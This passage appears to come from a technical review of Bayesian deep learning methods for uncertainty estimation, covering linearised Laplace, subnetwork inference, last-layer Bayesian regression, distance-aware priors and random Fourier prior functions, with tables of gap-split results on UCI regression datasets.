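A network with two weights, f(x) = w·u·x, illustrates the problem. Suppose many observations at x = 1 fix the output there at 1. With standard normal priors, one of the two most probable settings is w = u = 1. The gradient at x = 1 is then (1, 1), so the Gaussian fixes the sum of the weights and leaves their difference at its prior variance. Draws from it therefore have the form w = 1 + t and u = 1 − t, where t has variance ½.

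In the linearised network, the two changes cancel and the output stays at 1. In the original network, the output is

(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t²,

which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The weights that fit the data lie on the curve w·u = 1, but the Gaussian spreads along a straight line that touches the curve at one point. Most draws from it therefore fit the data badly, however many observations there are.

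Daxberger and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, explain why linearising helps. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Gaussian with covariance Σ is the exact posterior of the linearised network but only a rough approximation to the original network's posterior. Predicting with the linearised network removes this mismatch.

### Inference over part of a network

The full covariance matrix quickly becomes too large to store. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, it would need about 500 terabytes. Daxberger and colleagues therefore applied linearised Laplace to a small part of the network, called a subnetwork:

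1. Train the whole network to get the MAP weights.
2. Estimate the posterior variance of each weight with a cheap approximation that ignores correlations.
3. Select the weights with the largest variances and fix the others at their MAP values.
4. Compute the full covariance matrix of the selected weights and predict with the linearised network.

They also widen the prior on the selected weights to make up for the weights left out. If the subnetwork contains 1% of the weights, each of those weights gets 100 times its original prior variance.

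The selection rule can pick weights that have no effect on the fit, because the input weights of a ReLU unit that is off at every training point keep their full prior variance. In the image classifier, the first version of the rule selected many such weights, so Daxberger and colleagues switched to variances estimated from the weights' movement during training. The input weights of an inactive unit could still affect predictions at test inputs in a gap, where the unit might switch on.

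One experiment compared subnetworks with other approximations in a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 2,600 weights, using a one-dimensional dataset with two clusters. All the methods made the same mean predictions, so only the error bars differed. Subnetworks with 50%, 3% and 1% of the weights kept more of the full method's uncertainty than either a diagonal Gaussian over all the weights or inference over the last layer alone. Even randomly chosen subnetworks kept some uncertainty between the clusters, though at small sizes they kept less than subnetworks chosen by variance.

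The width of these error bars depended partly on the prior. With a prior variance of 1, the full method's error bars covered the whole plot, so Daxberger and colleagues reduced the variance to 1/3. The comparison shows which approximations keep the uncertainty that the prior allows, but not whether that amount of uncertainty is right.

They also took the result as evidence against the claim in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks don't need correlated weights. The evidence is fairly weak, because they centred the diagonal Gaussian on an ordinary MAP solution. A network trained from the start with independent weights could reach a different solution, where ignoring correlations would do less harm.

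On the wine, kin8nm and protein data, they used networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units. In three of the six combinations of dataset and split type, the log-likelihood rose abruptly as they added weights to the subnetwork, then levelled off. A subnetwork of a large network also tended to do better than full inference over a small network with the same number of uncertain weights. They left out the energy and naval datasets, so the best evidence that a subnetwork keeps in-between uncertainty still comes from the toy dataset.

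### Exact regression on learned features

Last-layer inference, the method behind the NeuralLinear models mentioned earlier, treats the hidden layers as a fixed set of features. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs of the last hidden layer, with a 1 added for the bias. Bayesian linear regression on these features gives the function variance

φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x), with V⁻¹ = I/α + (φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(x_N)φ(x_N)ᵀ)/σ²,

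where I is the identity matrix and α is the prior variance of the output weights. The calculation is exact once the features and the noise level are known, and it keeps all the correlations between output weights. For a layer of 50 units it requires inverting only a 51-by-51 matrix.

Two inputs are close in this model if the hidden layers give them similar features. Fixing the hidden layers removes some of the uncertainty. In the network with two kinks, the standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.46 when all seven weights are uncertain, but 0.16 when only the output weights and bias are.

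The remaining uncertainty depends on where training happens to put the kinks. If both were to the left of −1, the features would be straight lines between the clusters, and the output at x = 0 would always be the average of the outputs at −1 and 1. Its standard deviation would be 0.007, less than at the data. A straight line fits the two clusters as well as a bent one, so bending a feature in the gap does not improve the fit.

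Ober and Rasmussen identified this as a weakness of training the features by MAP, and tried to fix it by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the training targets, averaged over the output weights. This takes the Bayesian regression into account during training. But the marginal likelihood still depends on the features only at the training inputs, and maximising it can also cause overfitting, because the many hidden-layer weights can be adjusted to drive the estimated noise towards zero. In one version, they added a penalty on the weights to limit overfitting ("regularised" in the table). In another, they put a prior on the noise variance and averaged over it, and either learned the settings of the priors with the same objective or tuned them on validation data.

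| Model, two hidden layers | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | −0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.55 ± 2.39 | 5.70 ± 0.09 | −61.22 ± 28.17 |
| Regression on MAP features | −0.71 ± 0.09 | −5.89 ± 2.43 | 6.65 ± 0.04 | −41.73 ± 14.80 |
| Regularised marginal likelihood | −0.69 ± 0.06 | −95.79 ± 51.96 | 8.58 ± 0.03 | −12,294.53 ± 7,478.34 |
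| Averaged noise, learned priors | −0.61 ± 0.05 | −4.22 ± 1.26 | 8.61 ± 0.06 | −5.84 ± 1.40 |
| Averaged noise, tuned priors | −0.54 ± 0.04 | −3.87 ± 1.20 | 7.96 ± 0.08 | −2.29 ± 0.99 |

*Average test log-likelihood in nats, with one standard error; higher is better.*

On naval, the regularised model had one of the best random-split scores and by far the worst gap score, −12,295. Its predictions in the gap were more accurate than the MAP network's, with a root mean squared error of 0.01 instead of 0.03, but a score that low with errors that small implies error bars narrower than 0.0001. The model had fitted the simulated data so closely that it learned almost no noise, and its features left too little function variance in the gap to compensate.

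The models with averaged noise fitted the random splits about as closely but were far less overconfident in the gap. With learned priors, the random-split score of 8.61 corresponds to an error bar of about 0.00004, and the gap score implies one 20 to 75 times as wide, a range that reflects rounding in the published error. Part of the increase probably comes from a higher noise level learned on the gap splits, because the MAP network has no function variance and yet, by the same calculation, its error bars are about three times as wide there. The rest suggests real in-between uncertainty, but it was still too small, since the typical error in the gap was nearly five predicted standard deviations.

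Ober and Rasmussen's scores do not support their description of the two-layer model with tuned priors as by far the best in the gaps. The one-layer version scored higher on six datasets, including energy and naval. Its score on naval was −1.17, which is still worse than always predicting the average target.

They also tried a cubic function with training data from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. Regression on MAP features seemed to represent uncertainty in the gap even worse than the plain MAP network, although it was better at the outer edges. Exact inference over the output weights therefore does not guarantee extra uncertainty in the gap when the features are unsuitable.

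Last-layer regression usually improves performance on random splits. Among the ten models that Ober and Rasmussen compared, the two-layer model with tuned priors had an average rank of 3.29, while the two-layer MAP network had 6.87. However, the model needed a lot of tuning. Ober and Rasmussen tried about 60 groups of settings for most models, and when they used sensible default values instead, the log-likelihood of every two-layer model was significantly worse on at least one dataset.

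### Features trained to disagree

In their work on uncertainty-aware bases, Thakur and colleagues changed the training so that the features would vary where there is no data. They attached several output layers, or heads, to the same hidden layers. Each head had to fit the training data, and a penalty discouraged the heads from having similar slopes. After training, they discarded the heads and used exact Bayesian regression on the features.

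The example with the misplaced kinks shows why this can help. If all the features are straight between the clusters, any two heads that fit both clusters must agree throughout the gap. Their slopes can differ there only if some features bend in the gap, and the Bayesian regression can then use those features to represent uncertainty. Like ordinary last-layer regression, the method measures distance through the learned features, so the user does not have to choose a distance between inputs.

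If the diversity penalty is too weak, the heads can still make similar predictions in the gap, but a penalty that is too strong can worsen the fit and lower accuracy on random splits.

### Priors that depend on the distance to the data

*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso et al., 2022) makes the prior on the weights depend on how far the test input is from the training set. The method corrects a model after training and can be used with different approximate posteriors.

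A wider prior increases the uncertainty only in the combinations of weights that the data leave undetermined. In the two-kink network under linearised Laplace, tripling the prior standard deviation of every weight would raise the error bar at x = 0 from 0.46 to 1.39 but leave the one at x = 1 near 0.01. A distance-aware prior would raise the error bars only for predictions far from the data.

The method assumes that distance from the training set indicates how uncertain the model's predictions should be. This is plausible for naval, one of the five gap datasets tested, where removing three speeds leaves a large gap. It is less plausible when many features vary independently, because a gap in one of them barely changes the distance to the training points.

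Scores on random splits should drop only slightly for dense datasets, since most test points are close to training points, where the prior hardly changes. The risk is greater for small datasets with many features, where ordinary test points may already be far from their neighbours. A wider prior could lower the score there if the predictions are accurate despite that distance.

### Random Fourier priors

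In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues used a prior on functions instead of weights. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trying actions and can use uncertainty to decide what to explore, but they first tested their error bars on regression problems with gaps in the training data.

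Their model adds a fixed random function, called the prior function, to a trainable network, called the corrector. Training makes the corrector cancel the prior function at the training inputs. If the cancellation works only near the data, the sum is close to zero there and varies elsewhere. The model uses ten random prior functions, each with its own corrector, and the spread of the ten sums gives the modelled function's standard deviation. A separate network learns the mean prediction.

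The result depends on the shape of the prior functions. Earlier work mostly used random ReLU networks, which were almost straight lines over the range of the toy data. If the prior function and the corrector are both straight lines, a corrector that cancels the prior function at two clusters also cancels it everywhere between them.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU networks with sums of cosine waves:

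g(x) = √(2/m) [cos(ω₁·x + b₁) + … + cos(ω_m·x + b_m)].

They used m = 1,024 waves. Each frequency ωᵢ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and each shift bᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. The resulting functions are close to draws from the kind of Gaussian process in the earlier wrong-prior example, with length scale ℓ.

In that example, the data fixed the function's values at x = −1 and x = 1, and exact inference with ℓ = 1 gave a standard deviation of 0.59 at x = 0. It would be 0.17 with ℓ = 2 and 0.98 with ℓ = 0.5. A trained corrector has to cancel the same variation, although it does not perform exact inference.

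In the one-dimensional test, Diaz-Bone and colleagues used three narrow clusters of 50 points and a target drawn from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1. Between the clusters, an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and the model with ReLU priors had low uncertainty even though their predictions were wrong. The model with the Fourier prior still had high uncertainty there. The test favours the Fourier prior because its length scale was also 1.

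The ensemble result differs from the one-dimensional tests of 2020, where ensembles were more uncertain between clusters. An ensemble has no explicit prior function, so its uncertainty in a gap depends on how much its networks' predictions happen to differ there. That can change with the network, the training and the data.

### The 2026 gap results

Diaz-Bone and colleagues then tested gap splits of eight UCI datasets, leaving out Boston housing. They scaled each column using its 1st and 99th percentiles and clipped it to between 0 and 1. They reserved 10% of the points outside the gap as familiar test points.

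Every dataset had exactly ten splits. If a dataset had fewer than ten features, the splits cycled through them again, so the power plant data, with four features, had three splits each for two features and two each for the others. If a dataset had more than ten, as the wine and naval data did, some features never defined a gap. The averages are therefore not directly comparable with the 2019 averages.

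They reported two measures. The first, the detection score, is the chance that a badly predicted gap point has a wider error bar than a familiar point. A gap point counts as badly predicted if its error is larger than 90% of the errors on familiar points. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second is the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error over both groups of points.

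| Dataset | Ensemble | ReLU prior | Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.5 | Fourier prior, ℓ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.76 / 0.37 | 0.87 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.29 | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| Energy | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| Kin8nm | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.06 | 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.03 |
| Naval | 0.99 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.66 |
| Protein | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.02 | 0.78 / 0.04 |
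| Power plant | 0.56 / 0.01 | 0.61 / −0.01 | 0.80 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
| Red wine | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.62 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.14 |
| Yacht | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.16 | 0.96 / 0.18 | 0.98 / 0.15 |
| Average of the eight | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| Toy Gaussian process | 0.93 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.39 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.60 |

*Detection score / correlation between standard deviation and error; higher is better for both.*

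The shorter Fourier prior was the best at finding badly predicted gap points on average, but the ensemble's uncertainty had the best correlation with the errors. On the power plant data, for example, changing from the ensemble to the shorter Fourier prior raises the detection score from 0.56 to 0.91, but the correlation with the errors stays near zero. The Fourier model's uncertainty is higher in the gap, but it doesn't indicate which predictions are bad.

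This is because the corrector was trained on the inputs but not the targets in these tests, so its error bars depend only on where the inputs are. They will be equally wide for a gap in an important feature and a gap in an irrelevant feature on the same scale. The ensemble is trained on the targets, and it had the better correlation on the energy dataset, where errors in the gap vary a lot. Energy was also the only dataset on which both Fourier priors had a lower detection score than the ensemble.

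The correlations have a further limitation for these datasets, because the noise-free targets are unknown. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead compared predictions with the output of a reference network trained on the full dataset, including the points in the gap. They noted that the correlations therefore measure agreement with this network, not with the true function. If the reference network is wrong somewhere, a model that makes the same mistake will seem accurate there.

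Neither measure shows whether the error bars have the right width, because dividing every error bar by 100 would leave both scores unchanged. The near-perfect detection scores on naval therefore don't mean that any of the methods would have avoided the extremely low log-likelihoods of 2019. On the toy data, the ReLU prior has a detection score of almost 1 even though its error bars between the clusters are much too narrow, because those at the clusters are narrower still.

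The Fourier prior's main assumption about distance is its length scale, which the user chooses to set how quickly correlation falls with distance. A difference of a given size counts equally in every scaled feature. The best detection score came from the shortest of the five length scales tested, so an even shorter one might have done better. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the best length scale ranged from 1 to 7.5, depending on the task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledged that such simple smoothness assumptions may become a limitation for higher-dimensional inputs.

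A short length scale could also worsen the uncertainty estimates on random splits. The separate mean network keeps its accuracy, but the error bars can become wide at ordinary test points with few close neighbours. Measuring this effect would require the log-likelihood or the coverage of the intervals on familiar data, because detection scores and correlations do not capture it.
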